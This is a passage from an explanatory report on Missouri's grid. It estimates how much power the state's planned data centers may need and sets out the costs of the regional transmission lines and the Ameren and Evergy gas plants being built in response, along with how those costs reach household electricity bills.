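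Under winter peak conditions, full lines have limited how much power SPP South can exchange with SPP North, and the department expects upgrades that entered service in early 2025 to help. Western Missouri might also benefit from links to more distant regions. When prices in SPP South were highest, prices in the neighboring region to the west, mainly Arizona and New Mexico, were on average near the middle of their usual range, which suggests that region often had spare power.

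SPP's planners found seven times as many basic reliability problems in their 2024 plan as in their 2023 plan. This is the draft's most alarming figure for Missouri's half of SPP, but it may have little to do with Missouri. The main voltage problems were in southern New Mexico and around Lake Sakakawea in North Dakota, two areas where oil and gas development has raised demand. Southern New Mexico is in the same study region as Kansas City, so the needs of SPP South partly reflect oil fields hundreds of miles away. Some of the other problems, such as overheating lines, could be in Missouri, but the draft doesn't list their locations.

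In MISO Central, planners expect more power to pass through the region as companies build new plants farther north. They also expect larger flows into and out of Michigan, which would export surplus solar power by day and import electricity at night. An earlier MISO study found that existing lines would have trouble delivering enough power once wind and solar supplied more than about 30% of yearly demand. MISO lost 3.6 GW of generating capacity to retirements in 2024, more than any other grid operator. The department also presents one of MISO's major rounds of line construction as a response to faster growth in demand.

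The department says in its introduction that the final chapter will explore which connections between and within regions have the greatest longer-term need for more capacity. But the chapter gives only national conclusions from the two computer models and from studies of how regions could share power. It doesn't rank the regions or identify any future need in MISO Central or SPP South.

### What is missing for Missouri

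The draft does not estimate how much Missouri will need to spend on its grid, list Missouri lines that need upgrades, or give the share of the state's needs that comes from data centers. Apart from the names of organizations, Missouri appears in the main text only in the passages on SPP's congested edge and Winter Storm Elliott.

One reason may be the choice of sources. The supplement's list of reviewed reports includes plans by individual utilities in Idaho, Georgia, New Mexico and other states, but none by a Missouri utility. The evidence about Missouri comes mostly from reports by MISO, SPP and their market monitors, which cover several states. The detailed congestion figures for both markets are from 2023 and the main regional plans are from 2024, so they also predate many of the large data center projects that utilities are now planning for.

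The regional plans give costs for particular lines, which later sections describe. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates data center demand state by state.

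## How much electricity are Missouri's data centers likely to use?

If developers build every data center on a widely reported list, Missouri's centers could need more than 7 GW of power and use about 52 million MWh a year. That is as much as the state's four investor-owned electric companies sold to all their customers in 2024. Signed contracts and projects under construction indicate lower demand, roughly 2 to 4.5 GW by the early 2030s. Even the low end would be about six times the capacity of the centers running at the end of 2026.

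### The fifty planned centers

Missouri will have 11 data centers running by the end of 2026, with a combined capacity of about 340 MW, according to the Axios article *Missouri's data center power demand is set to grow 20-fold* (Higginbotham and Sergent, 2026). Fifty more planned for later years would bring the total past 7,400 MW. Most of the growth would be around Kansas City. The figures come from the August 2026 records of Cleanview, a market intelligence company that tracks data center projects.

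Cleanview counts each building as a data center, according to *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026), a national article that also uses the company's data. Fifty data centers could therefore belong to far fewer projects. One proposal near Pacific, a small city southwest of St. Louis, had up to 16 buildings.

Neither article explains how far along a project must be to count as planned. Some developers on such a list have bought land, signed a contract for power and started digging, while others may have done little more than announce an idea. Nationally, Cleanview lists more than 3,000 data centers, and Sergent thinks developers are unlikely to build them all. About 450 of them have no completion date.

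The national list includes only 45 canceled projects, but that count may well be too low. Developers can stop work without announcing it, and Missouri alone has had at least four withdrawn or failed proposals since 2024. Many of the listed projects are also new and may still be canceled.

### From megawatts to megawatt-hours

The 7,400 MW figure is the most the centers could draw at once. If they averaged 80% of that over the 8,760 hours in a year, they would use 51.9 million MWh. Cleanview considers an average of two-thirds of capacity typical for a data center, which would lower the total to 43 million MWh.

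The four investor-owned companies, which serve about two-thirds of Missouri households, sold 51.8 million MWh in the state in 2024. If they have a similar share of all sales, Missouri uses a little under 80 million MWh a year, and the fifty new centers would raise that by more than half.

The new data centers would raise peak demand by a smaller percentage than they would raise annual sales. Annual sales of just under 80 million MWh equal an average load of about 9 GW. Utilities and grid operators measure peaks for their own territories, which don't follow state borders, but a load factor of 50% to 60% would imply a statewide peak of about 15 to 18 GW. The new centers would add roughly a third to a half to that. A data center has a higher load factor than homes and offices, so it adds more energy for each megawatt of peak.

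The table applies both load factors to several amounts of capacity. The rows for Ameren and for the two campuses near Kansas City use figures explained below.

| Capacity | Energy per year at two-thirds load | Energy per year at 80% load |
|---|---|---|
| 340 MW: centers running by the end of 2026 | 2.0 million MWh | 2.4 million MWh |
| 1,200 MW: growth Ameren assumes by the end of 2030 | 7.0 million MWh | 8.4 million MWh |
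| 2,800 MW: Ameren's signed service agreements | 16 million MWh | 20 million MWh |
| 4,100 MW: those agreements plus two campuses near Kansas City | 24 million MWh | 29 million MWh |
| 7,400 MW: every center on Cleanview's list | 43 million MWh | 52 million MWh |

Estimated electricity use depends much more on which data centers are built than on how close to full capacity they run. Changing the load factor moves the largest total by about 9 million MWh, while counting only the 4,100 MW cuts it by about 20 million MWh.

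### What Ameren has signed and what it expects

Ameren's filings and earnings calls show how large inquiries turn into contracts and then, more slowly, into demand. In Ameren Missouri's *2025 Change in Preferred Plan* (2025), the utility told state regulators that growing interest from data centers had helped make its 2023 plan outdated. Possible customers had asked about roughly 3 GW, and those representing 1.8 GW of that had signed construction agreements to connect their sites to the grid. Ameren cautioned that other steps remained. S&P Global (2025) reported that developers signed construction agreements for about 700 MW more in the third quarter of 2025.

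An electric service agreement is a stronger commitment because it sets the terms on which the customer will buy power. In February 2026, Ameren (2026) announced that it had just signed 2.2 GW of these agreements in Missouri. Later that year, it put the total at 2.8 GW and named Google and Amazon among the companies investing in its territory.

| Ameren's large customers in Missouri | Amount | Date of figure |
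|---|---|---|
| Total interest, including signed construction contracts | About 3 GW | February 2025 |
| Signed construction contracts | 1.8 GW | February 2025 |
| Signed electric service agreements | 2.2 GW | February 2026 |
| Signed electric service agreements | 2.8 GW | Later in 2026 |
| New demand assumed by the end of 2030 | 1.2 GW | February 2026 |
| New demand assumed by 2032 | 1.5 GW | 2025 |
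| New demand assumed by 2040 | 2.5 GW | 2025 |

The forecasts for 2032 and 2040 are from Ameren Missouri's *2025 IRP Annual Update* (2025), a yearly revision of its long-term resource plan. They are lower than the signed total partly because a data center takes years to fill. A customer may reserve 500 MW, open one building that uses 100 MW, and add more buildings as it gets chips and finds work for them. In May 2026, Ameren told investors that the service agreements would raise its sales above the forecast if customers increased their use faster than it had assumed. It planned to revise the forecast as customers announced projects, broke ground and continued construction.

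Large customers account for most of the growth Ameren expects this decade. The company assumes they will need 1.2 GW by the end of 2030, along with sales growth of 6.2% a year. Four years of growth at that rate, starting from the 30.8 million MWh it sold in 2024, would add 8.4 million MWh. A 1.2 GW load with an 80% load factor would use the same amount in a year. The match depends on the starting year and the load factor, but it implies little growth from homes and ordinary businesses.

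Ameren published a 20-year plan on September 28, 2026. Grumke (2026), in *Data centers drive huge power plant buildout in Ameren Missouri 20-year plan*, reported that the utility now considers data centers the primary driver of growth in demand. Walton (2026), in *Ameren Missouri files 20-year plan with 10.6 GW of gas additions*, reported that the plan includes 10.6 GW of new gas plants. That figure doesn't measure how much electricity data centers will use, because a utility also builds plants to replace old ones and to keep some in reserve.

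Ameren has treated its own forecasts as uncertain. A filing list kept by the Missouri Public Service Commission includes an Ameren table comparing plans under seven cases for data center demand. Choosing the wrong case could be expensive, and Geoff Marke, the consumer advocate's economist, objected to a set of solar and battery projects on these grounds in 2026. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Geoff Marke*, he wrote that the only reason to buy the extra solar power and batteries now, at inflated prices, was "projected data center load," and questioned whether the data centers had made a firm commitment.

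### The projects near Kansas City

The largest projects in western Missouri are past the proposal stage. Google's Project Mica, in the part of Kansas City north of the Missouri River, could draw up to 500 MW. Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI, is building an 800 MW campus in Independence. Higginbotham and Sergent reported that Nebius broke ground in May 2026, after a judge blocked residents from forcing a public vote on the project. They also reported that the company's chairman expects the first phase to open by mid-2027.

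These two campuses and Ameren's 2.8 GW of service agreements add up to 4.1 GW. The 340 MW already running by the end of 2026 brings the total to a little over 4.4 GW, the upper end of the range given at the start of this section. That total excludes any other large customers Evergy has signed.

If Ameren's forecast of 1.2 GW by the end of 2030 is right and the two campuses are half full by then, the total including existing centers would be about 2.2 GW, the lower end of the range. The true figure could fall outside this range, but the range is based on contracts and construction sites, which are better evidence than announcements.

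Some of this power will come from outside the public grid. Nebius plans to eventually run its campus on a gas plant at Blue Valley, the site of a retired power station. The plant should grow from 250 MW to around 1,100 MW by the end of 2029, which would be more than the campus needs. Independence also has a city-owned electric utility, so Evergy's forecasts may not include the campus. The total capacity of data centers is therefore not a forecast of how much load a particular utility or line will have to carry.

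### Why proposals overstate demand

If a developer asks three utilities how soon they could supply one 300 MW data center, each utility may record 300 MW of interest, for a total of 900 MW, even though the developer will build only one. Utilities can't easily remove the duplicates because developers often keep their plans secret. Contracts that require a deposit or minimum payment help separate serious customers from the rest, which is one reason Ameren's signed total is more useful than its earlier count of inquiries.

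Local opposition has stopped several Missouri projects before they reached that stage. The biggest was near Pacific, where Beltline Energy, an Atlanta developer, asked the city in January 2026 to annex about 500 acres of rural land for up to 16 buildings. St. Louis Magazine's *Pacific residents push back on $16B data center* reported that the project would have cost up to $16 billion, taken eight years to build and drawn as much as 1.2 GW when complete. Residents at a crowded meeting objected to noise, lower property values and the loss of farmland, and some aldermen were already inclined to refuse the request.

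Beltline needed several approvals. The City of Pacific's *Special Planning and Zoning Commission Agenda* (2026) scheduled a hearing on February 25 for about 155 acres of the site. Franklin County's planners were due to consider rezoning requests for Beltline and a rival project in March, according to the Sierra Club's *Franklin County Lifted its Own Six-Month Pause on Data Centers* (2026). The city and county requests for Beltline were probably for the same land, which was still outside the city, so a count of applications could have included the project twice.

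On August 5, Pacific stopped accepting data center applications for a year. Two days later its mayor, Debbie Kelley, announced that Beltline had withdrawn its proposal. Oladimeji (2026) quoted her statement in *Beltline Energy Pulls Data Center Proposal in Pacific*, a report for the trade site Baxtel. In January, as an alderwoman, Kelley had criticized the secrecy agreements that some people in the city had signed over the project.

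The withdrawal removed 1.2 GW of possible demand, as much as Ameren assumed large customers would add by the end of 2030. But the project was still at an early stage, and its land had not yet been annexed or rezoned. Its collapse is good evidence against counting early proposals as future demand, but much weaker evidence about whether Google or Amazon will use the power they have contracted for.

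Other Missouri proposals failed at a similar stage:

- In Peculiar, a town of 6,000 south of Kansas City, a 500-acre project announced in January 2024 failed after a dispute that the University of Michigan later used as a case study.
- In St. Charles, the developer CRG Cumulus withdrew its plans for a 440-acre AI data center in August 2025, as reported in KBIA's *Public opposition sinks St. Charles data center plans* (2025).
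- In St. Joseph, a local businessman's company withdrew a 130-acre proposal in June 2026, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Developer Withdraws Data Center Proposal in St. Joseph, Missouri*.

Kansas City's planning commission also voted unanimously in August 2026 to block a 384-foot data center on top of a historic downtown building (Flores, 2026, *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*).

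Opposition does not always succeed. In November 2026, the developer TerraWatt, which still planned to build a $3.1 billion data center in St. Louis, persuaded a judge to throw out some of the project's renewable energy requirements (Mansouri, 2026, *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements for Midtown St. Louis*).

Projects that go ahead may still open late. Analysts at the research firm Sightline Climate told Axios that as many as half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be delayed. A delay doesn't reduce eventual demand, but it can leave a utility with a new power plant and too few customers for it.

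Data centers also tend to use less power than they reserve. An operator needs enough capacity for the hottest day, when cooling takes the most power, and for times when nearly all the computers are busy. It may also reserve capacity for equipment it hasn't bought yet. If a center with 300 MW of capacity used two-thirds of it on average, the share Cleanview gives as typical, it would use an average of 200 MW.

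### Why the forecasts could be too low

Ameren has already replaced one forecast because it was too low. Less than two years after filing its 2023 plan, it issued a 2025 forecast that added 1.5 GW of demand from large customers by 2032. It has since signed service agreements for nearly twice that amount. If those customers' demand reaches the full amount in their agreements by the early 2030s, the 2025 forecast will also have been too low, even if no one else signs a contract.

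Individual projects can also grow. Sergent reported that the next generation of data centers will use, on average, 2.5 times as much power as those opening in 2026. Near Tonganoxie, Kansas, the developer Cloverleaf doubled its Project Bluestem to 1.2 GW. News of the increase came in September 2026, after Cleanview compiled the August records, so Cleanview's Kansas total of nearly 1,400 MW may already have been out of date. Growth in Kansas also matters to western Missouri because both rely on some of the same congested SPP lines.

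The effect of better technology is harder to predict. More efficient chips use less electricity for each task, but they also make AI cheaper, so people may use much more of it. A forecast that assumes today's level of use could therefore be too high or too low. Before 2030, though, how quickly companies can get equipment, permits and power connections will probably limit electricity use by Missouri's data centers more than demand for AI will.

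### How much of the demand is for AI

The totals from Cleanview and Ameren do not separate AI from other computing. Nebius's campus is clearly for AI, and its 800 MW is about 11% of the new capacity on Cleanview's list, if the list includes the whole campus. Lambda, another company that rents out computers for AI, has also planned a data center in Kansas City. KSHB, a local television station, reported that the center was due to start receiving power in June 2026.

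Google's and Amazon's centers are harder to classify. Both companies develop AI, but they also store files, host websites and run ordinary software for other businesses. They can change a building's use by replacing its computers. The recent jump in the size of projects suggests that AI accounts for much of the growth, but the evidence doesn't support attributing a specific amount, such as 7,400 MW, to AI.

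A power line has to carry the same load whether the computers are running AI or something else. The distinction matters more for forecasting electricity use, because a fall in AI spending would hurt a company like Nebius more than one with many other uses for its buildings.

### Using less power at peak hours

A data center that can cut its demand for a few hours may need much less new grid capacity than its size suggests. For example, a center that draws a steady 400 MW uses about 3.5 million MWh a year. If it halved its use of grid power during the grid's 100 most strained hours of the year, it would give up 20,000 MWh, less than 1% of its yearly total. The grid would need 200 MW less capacity to serve it at those times.

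Operators can do this by switching to batteries or generators, or by postponing work. They can sometimes pause training an AI model for an hour, but they usually can't pause a service that answers customers' questions. Generators make noise and pollution, and postponing work loses money for a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips, because the chips sit idle.

Grid operators may call on this ability in an emergency, as Energy Secretary Wright urged them to do during the East Coast heat wave. Planners need a firmer commitment before they can leave a power line or power plant out of their plans. If a data center has promised to cut its use but can refuse when asked, the utility still has to be ready to supply the center's full demand.

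The gas plant in Independence could reduce demand on the grid for most of the year, not just at peak hours. How much new transmission the plant avoids depends on what Nebius does when it breaks down. If Nebius is willing to shut down its computers, the grid needs little extra capacity for the campus. If Nebius wants to draw power from the grid instead, the lines may have to be big enough for all 800 MW, even though they would rarely carry that much.

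## Which lines and power plants are planned, and what will they cost?

Power plants will probably cost Missouri far more than transmission lines over the next few years. From 2026 to 2030, Evergy's two Missouri companies plan to spend about $7.0 billion on new plants and $1.3 billion on transmission. The grid operators MISO and SPP have approved more than $40 billion of regional lines, but these cross many states, and only $872 million of the largest portfolio is for work in Missouri. Data centers are a major reason for the new plants but had less to do with the regional lines, because MISO and SPP planned many of these before most current data center proposals appeared.

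Adding these amounts would not give a total for Missouri, because the plans cover different years and a utility's budget can include its own work on a regional line, which the sum would count twice.

### Regional lines

MISO and SPP have adopted four large sets of regional lines since 2022.

| Plan | Year | Cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO's first long-range portfolio | 2022 | $10.3 billion | 18 projects, over 2,000 miles |
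| MISO's second long-range portfolio | 2024 | $21.8 billion | 24 projects, 3,631 miles |
| Joint MISO-SPP projects | 2024 | $1.7 billion | 5 projects, 490 miles |
| SPP's annual plan | 2024 | $7.7 billion | Probably over 2,000 miles, new and upgraded |

MISO presented the 2022 portfolio as a way to keep the grid reliable while the mix of power plants changes, and estimated that its benefits would average 2.6 times its costs. Missouri regulators have since considered individual lines from MISO's long-range plans. Jeff Dodd testified before the Public Service Commission in July 2024 for Ameren Transmission Company of Illinois, an affiliate of Ameren Missouri (*Direct Testimony of Jeff L. Dodd*, 2024). Jeremiah Doner testified for MISO in another case that December (*Direct Testimony of Jeremiah Doner*, 2024).

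The 2024 portfolio includes a network of 765-kilovolt lines. Curran writes in *Advancing Transmission in the MISO Region* that one 765-kilovolt circuit can replace six single 345-kilovolt circuits, while using less land and losing less energy over long distances. PJM's *MISO Tranche 2.1 Evaluation Update* (2025) gives in-service dates of 2032 to 2034. The $21.8 billion covers only MISO's system. PJM has been studying whether the new lines would overload its neighboring grid, and any repairs there would cost extra.

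MISO (2024) told Missouri's regulators that the state's part of the portfolio would cost $872 million, or 4% of the total, compared with $4.3 billion in Minnesota. Missouri would benefit mainly from a new 345-kilovolt path north of its congested lines. In MISO's model of the future grid without the portfolio, nine lines and transformers in Missouri would exceed their limits by 3% to 28% in the worst conditions. Three of them are lines that end at the Montgomery substation. With the portfolio, none of the nine would go above 92% of its limit, and congestion in MISO's Missouri zone would fall by 56%.

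The joint projects are along the border between the two markets. They are meant to enable new power plants there, according to Enlit World's *MISO board approves ‘historic’ 8,000km transmission package*. Their cost is $1.7 billion, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Tranche 2.1 Transmission Projects*.

The Department of Energy says SPP's 2024 plan includes "over 2,000 new and upgraded transmission lines," but it almost certainly means miles. Dividing the plan's $7.7 billion among 2,000 lines would leave less than $4 million for each, enough for only two or three miles. The Branson Overlay, an SPP project that reaches Missouri, should make the grid in parts of Kansas and Missouri more reliable and better able to withstand bad weather. *Evergy Sees Opportunities in Midwest's Data Center Buildout* (Ploch, 2026) puts its cost at nearly $1 billion. Evergy's share of the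 work is a 133-mile line from Kansas to Oklahoma and a larger substation in Kansas, so a lot of the construction will be outside Missouri.

### Is MISO's 2024 portfolio worth the money?

MISO expects the portfolio's benefits to be 1.8 to 3.5 times its costs across the Midwest. For Missouri's zone, MISO's low estimate is 1.3 times, with benefits of $2.9 billion and costs of $2.2 billion over 20 years. That cost is much higher than $872 million because the zone helps pay for lines in other states, and presumably because customers also pay for financing, taxes and upkeep.

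| Benefit to Missouri's zone over 20 years | Low estimate |
|---|---|
| Building fewer power plants | $1,243 million |
| Lower carbon emissions | $552 million |
| Fewer reliability problems | $353 million |
| Cheaper fuel and less congestion | $232 million |
| Other | $530 million |
| Total | $2,910 million |

The largest benefit depends on utilities building fewer power plants. Better lines let neighboring areas share plants, so each needs fewer of its own. If Missouri's utilities build just as many anyway, the zone's benefits drop to $1.7 billion, which is less than its costs. The carbon benefit depends on a price of $85 a ton, which nobody in Missouri pays. Without that benefit, the zone's ratio of benefits to costs is just under 1.1.

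In July 2025, regulators in North Dakota, Montana, Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana filed the Concerned Commissions' *Complaint re MISO Tranche 2.1 Benefit Calculations* (2025) with FERC. They argued that the portfolio's costs exceed its benefits, so it doesn't qualify as a set of "Multi-Value Projects," as MISO had classified it. Missouri's commission did not join them. MISO assigned the costs to its Midwest zones, which don't include Arkansas, Mississippi or Louisiana, so those three states' objection seems less likely to be about their own bills.

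MISO's *LRTP Tranche 2.1 Benefits Analysis* (2024) found that the lines' benefits would exceed their costs even under a second, less favorable scenario. MISO also called the lines "least-regrets" projects, meaning they should be useful under a range of possible futures.

The growth of data centers since then probably strengthens MISO's case, because busier lines save more money. But under the low estimate, Missouri would gain nothing if costs rose by a third and benefits stayed the same. Such an increase is possible, since MISO's figures are in 2024 dollars and construction will continue into the 2030s. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission* reported growing backlogs at equipment manufacturers and an August 2026 executive order that lets the Energy Secretary block foreign grid equipment on security grounds.

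### Connecting a data center

A large new customer usually needs its own substation and a short line to the existing grid. Studies may also show that equipment farther away needs upgrading.

A project in Minnesota gives a rough idea of the cost. MISO (2025) reviewed a plan to build a substation for one new 40-megawatt customer in Glencoe. The utility would tap an existing 115-kilovolt line and add equipment to keep the voltage up if other parts of the grid failed. The whole project would cost $6.5 million, or about $160,000 per megawatt.

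Evergy's recently approved gas plants cost about $2.1 million per megawatt. At that price, enough gas capacity for a 40 MW customer would cost $84 million, almost 13 times as much as the grid connection. The ratio would be different for a 500 MW campus or a site far from a strong line, but the connection would probably still cost less than the gas capacity.

Missouri data centers must pay for their own grid connections and sign contracts for at least 12 years, KBIA (2026) reported in May. These rules cover the costs that are easiest to trace to one customer, but they don't settle who pays for the power plants and regional lines that data centers share with other customers.

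In December 2024, MISO's board approved 459 local transmission projects across 15 states, at a cost of $6.7 billion, for both reliability and load growth. A local project can serve many customers. These projects are separate from the $21.8 billion portfolio.

### Ameren's power plants

Ameren's plans have shifted toward gas. In its 2025 update, Ameren Missouri planned an efficient gas plant by 2032, along with 5,400 MW of wind and solar and 1,400 MW of batteries by the end of 2035. Its 20-year plan from September 2026 adds 10,600 MW of gas. It also drops earlier language about reaching net-zero carbon emissions, as Grumke reported.

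Several Ameren projects are already under way or before regulators:

- Castle Bluff, an 800 MW gas plant, has been under construction since 2025. Ameren Missouri (2026) describes it as "quick-start," so it can run when demand is high and shut down afterward.
- Three smaller plants with a combined capacity of 400 MW were due to enter service by the end of 2026.
- West Alton, a 2.1 GW gas plant, is the largest. Pattanaik (2026), in *Ameren Missouri to build 2.1GW West Alton Energy Center*, reported that it would be a combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat from its gas turbines to generate more electricity.
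- On December 4, 2026, Ameren announced that it had asked the Public Service Commission to approve six more projects. Kroesen (2026), in *Ameren Missouri seeks approval for six new energy projects across the state*, reported that they would help meet demand from economic development, data centers and other large customers.

Building 10.6 GW of gas plants would cost about $22 billion at the per-megawatt price of Evergy's approved plants. This estimate is rough because quick-start plants usually cost less per megawatt than combined-cycle ones, and construction prices could change a lot over 20 years. Ameren can also revise the plan, as it did in 2025.

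Environmental groups object to the reliance on fossil fuels. *Missouri activists protest Ameren plan to power data centers* (Grumke, 2026) describes an October march to Ameren's headquarters, where protesters called for lower bills and cleaner energy.

### Evergy's power plants

Evergy plans to build more than 5 GW of capacity in Kansas and Missouri by 2032, which would add about a third to its 15.8 GW fleet. According to Utility Dive, the new capacity includes 3.9 GW of gas, nearly 800 MW of solar and 450 MW of batteries. Evergy has budgeted $21.6 billion for all its companies from 2026 to 2030.

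Evergy files separate budgets with Missouri regulators for its two utilities, so the table combines Evergy Missouri West's *Capital Investment Plan Update* (2026) with Evergy Missouri Metro's *Capital Investment Plan Update* (2026). The last column compares the current and previous plans for 2025 to 2029 and covers both utilities.

| Spending, in millions | Missouri West, 2026–2030 | Missouri Metro, 2026–2030 | Both | Change from previous plan |
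|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power plants | $5,066 | $1,909 | $6,975 | +$2,768 |
| Existing power plants | $172 | $423 | $595 | +$73 |
| Transmission | $992 | $297 | $1,289 | +$315 |
| Distribution | $1,239 | $923 | $2,162 | +$15 |
| Computer systems and other | $195 | $252 | $447 | $0 |
| Total | $7,665 | $3,804 | $11,469 | +$3,172 |

In one year, Evergy raised its planned spending on new plants by $2.8 billion and barely changed its budget for local lines. Transmission spending rose by more than half at Missouri West but fell slightly at Missouri Metro.

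Missouri West's new plants include 1,065 MW of gas, due in 2029, 2030 and 2032, and two solar farms totaling 172 MW, due in spring 2027 (Higham and Gibbs, 2026, *Missouri’s second-biggest energy company wants to raise bills*). One of the solar farms is in Kansas, but Missouri customers help pay for it.

These budgets date from February 2026 and may already be too low. In August, Evergy estimated that its pending resource plans would add about $1 billion, and said it would need more plants to serve customers beyond the 3 GW it had signed. In November, *Kansas Citians speak out on Evergy's proposed power plant* (Ledonne, 2026) reported that the company wanted to build a $4.5 billion plant in Buchanan County, near St. Joseph. Some of that spending may already be in the budget, and some may fall after 2030, but the plant would cost far more than the $1 billion estimated in August.

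Evergy is also keeping some coal plants open longer. Ploch reported that Evergy agreed to delay closing the Lawrence plant in Kansas to supply a Panasonic battery factory. Mills (2026), in *AI Data Centers Drive Missouri's $5.3B Grid Upgrade*, put the total at around 2.8 GW of coal in Kansas and Missouri, with the plants' closure or conversion to another fuel delayed by at least five years. The 2.8 GW figure needs confirmation because the article's headline figure is wrong.

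### Where the $5.3 billion figure came from

Mills wrote that Evergy had disclosed a $5.3 billion grid buildout to serve five data center projects. The figure appears to come from Ploch's article, published 11 days earlier by Industrial Info Resources, which sells data on construction projects. Ploch gave $5.3 billion as the value of the Evergy projects in Industrial Info Resources' database. Evergy reported different totals in its filings with Missouri regulators.

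The $5.3 billion covers active and proposed projects in Kansas, Missouri and Oklahoma. About $2.2 billion of it is for gas plants, including two in Kansas, rather than grid upgrades. Ploch mentioned the five data center contracts in the same article but didn't attribute the whole $5.3 billion to them.

The database has a similar total for Ameren. Industrial Info Resources' *Ameren Plots Natural Gas-Fired Growth through 2045* lists more than $12 billion of projects, including about $4.6 billion for gas plants in Missouri. Such totals depend on which projects Industrial Info Resources tracks, and they can be well below a utility's own budget. Evergy's filings are a better source for its plans.

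### How much is due to data centers?

Calculating how much data centers add to the cost requires knowing what utilities would have built without them. Suppose replacing a worn-out line would cost $100 million, but the utility expects a data center nearby and installs a bigger line for $130 million. The data center caused $30 million of the spending, but the budget lists a single $130 million project. None of the public plans separates costs this way, so the last column below is a judgment based on timing and planners' stated reasons.

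| Spending | Main reasons | Likely role of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| MISO's 2022 portfolio | Changing mix of power plants | Small |
| MISO's 2024 portfolio | Load growth, changing power plants, extreme weather | Moderate |
| Joint MISO-SPP projects | Connecting new power plants | Small |
| SPP's 2024 plan | Reliability, partly because of oil and gas demand | Unclear |
| A data center's own connection | The data center | All or nearly all |
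| Ameren's and Evergy's new plants | Growing demand, reserve rules, replacing old plants | Large |
| Poles, cables and local lines | Age and storms | Small |

MISO adopted its first portfolio before the release of ChatGPT. Its board approved the second in December 2024, two months before Ameren reported 1.8 GW of construction agreements with large customers. Doner, a MISO director, cited load growth as one reason for the second portfolio's 765-kilovolt lines, Utility Dive reported. Data centers were already part of that growth nationally. But MISO also had many new plants to connect. In November 2024, 12 GW of projects in Missouri were waiting for MISO's approval to connect, and another 3.6 GW had agreements but were not yet running.

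The evidence that data centers are driving construction is stronger for power plants. Ameren calls them the primary driver of growing demand. Evergy has signed contracts for 2.5 GW of data centers under its large-customer rates, compared with 0.5 GW of other large loads, some of which are smaller data centers. Still, data centers don't account for all of the $7.0 billion that Evergy's Missouri companies plan to spend on new plants. Evergy also cited SPP's stricter reserve rules as a reason for building, according to Utility Dive. These rules require utilities to have more capacity than they expect to need, in case plants fail or demand is unusually high, and would apply even without data centers.

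Spending on the local grid mostly has causes that predate data centers. Evergy's *Missouri Metro Rate Review* describes the replacement of thousands of wooden poles and old underground cables, and states that the company's request for higher rates includes no data center costs. Evergy has reason to emphasize this, but its budget supports the claim, since distribution spending hardly changed as the data center contracts came in. Ameren Missouri's *Storm hardening, electric grid upgrades and new generation underpin request* (2026) cites more extreme weather and growing demand. *Why do energy bills in Kansas and Missouri keep rising* (Wheaton, 2026) names the aging grid as a big factor, along with storms and data centers.

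### Getting more from existing lines

Utilities can avoid building some new lines by replacing the wires on old ones, which is called reconductoring. In a traditional wire, strands of aluminum carry the current and a steel core bears the weight. Some newer wires have a core of carbon fiber and other materials, which is lighter than steel and expands less when hot. These wires can hold more aluminum at the same width and run hotter without sagging too low.

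The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers check that heat is what limits the line and that the towers can hold the new wire.
2. Grid operators choose a time when they can switch the line off and send its power another way.
3. Crews hang pulleys on the towers and use the old wire to pull the new one through, a few miles at a time.
4. They tighten the new wire, clamp it in place and replace any switches or transformers that can't handle the higher current.
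5. The utility tests the line and raises its official limit.

Clean Power Press (2026) estimates the gain in capacity at 50% to 100%, so a 500 MW line might then carry 750 to 1,000 MW. But if a transformer at one end can handle only 600 MW, the line gains just 100 MW until the utility replaces the transformer.

Reconductoring is usually cheaper and faster than building a new line of similar capacity, because the utility already has the land and most of the towers. Buying land is a major cause of delay for new lines, and MISO's 2024 portfolio will take eight to ten years from approval to completion. The main disadvantages of reconductoring are that the old line has to be out of service during the work and that it can add only a limited amount of capacity. Doubling the capacity of a 345-kilovolt circuit provides much less than building one 765-kilovolt circuit, so reconductoring can't replace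 the largest regional projects.

Katie Jereza promised federal money for reconductoring in August. That money almost certainly came from SPARK, a program described in *Energy Department Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Utility Dive had reported that the department was due to choose the winners of the SPARK money that month.

SPARK is a new name for a program that began under President Biden. The 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act funds it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The September awards average about $80 million in federal money for each gigawatt of capacity the department expects to gain. The full cost is probably higher, since utilities normally pay part of it.

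## How does the cost of new lines and plants reach household bills?

Households pay for a power line or plant over decades, through a yearly charge that usually starts once the utility has finished building and regulators have approved the cost. A new data center lowers household bills if it pays more toward the grid than it adds to the grid's costs, and raises them if it pays less or closes too soon.

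Ameren Missouri has asked to raise household bills by about $13 a month from mid-2027. Its figures imply that the increase would be about 40 cents a month larger without data center contracts. But the request doesn't include any of the power plants that Ameren is adding or speeding up for data centers, so it doesn't show how those plants will affect bills.

### From construction cost to yearly charge

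A utility pays for construction with money from lenders and shareholders, then gradually recovers it from customers. Hipkiss (2026) explained the calculation of the annual revenue requirement for Ameren in *Direct Testimony of Stephen J. Hipkiss*. This is the total a utility needs to collect each year to cover operating and maintenance costs, depreciation, taxes, and a return on the property that serves customers.

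Depreciation pays back the original cost over the life of the line or plant. The return covers lenders' interest and shareholders' profit, and is calculated as a percentage of the rate base, roughly the value of the utility's property minus past depreciation. Ameren's request assumes a rate base of $16.7 billion, with shareholders financing 52% of it and earning a 10.25% profit on that share, according to AWP Alliance News' *Ameren Missouri seeks USD 343 million annual electric rate increase in Missouri* (2026). With interest on debt included, the return averages about 7.5% of the rate base, or $1.25 billion a year.

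Suppose Ameren builds a $100 million line that it expects to last 50 years. At the return and income tax rates in its request, customers would pay these amounts:

| Part of the yearly charge | First year | 26th year |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Return to lenders and shareholders | $7.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Income tax on shareholders' profit | $1.7 million | $0.8 million |
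| Total | $11.2 million | $6.6 million |

The charge shrinks because customers pay a return only on the part of the cost they haven't yet paid back. Over 50 years they would pay about $330 million, plus maintenance and property taxes. Inflation would make the later payments less of a burden, and tax deferrals could lower the total somewhat.

Equipment with a shorter life costs more per year. *Direct Testimony of Steven M. Wills* (2026) lists $9.6 million of projects that Ameren is carrying out for future data centers and other very large customers. These projects add $1.8 million to the yearly charge, almost a fifth of what they cost to build, partly because Ameren will write off one digital project at 20% a year.

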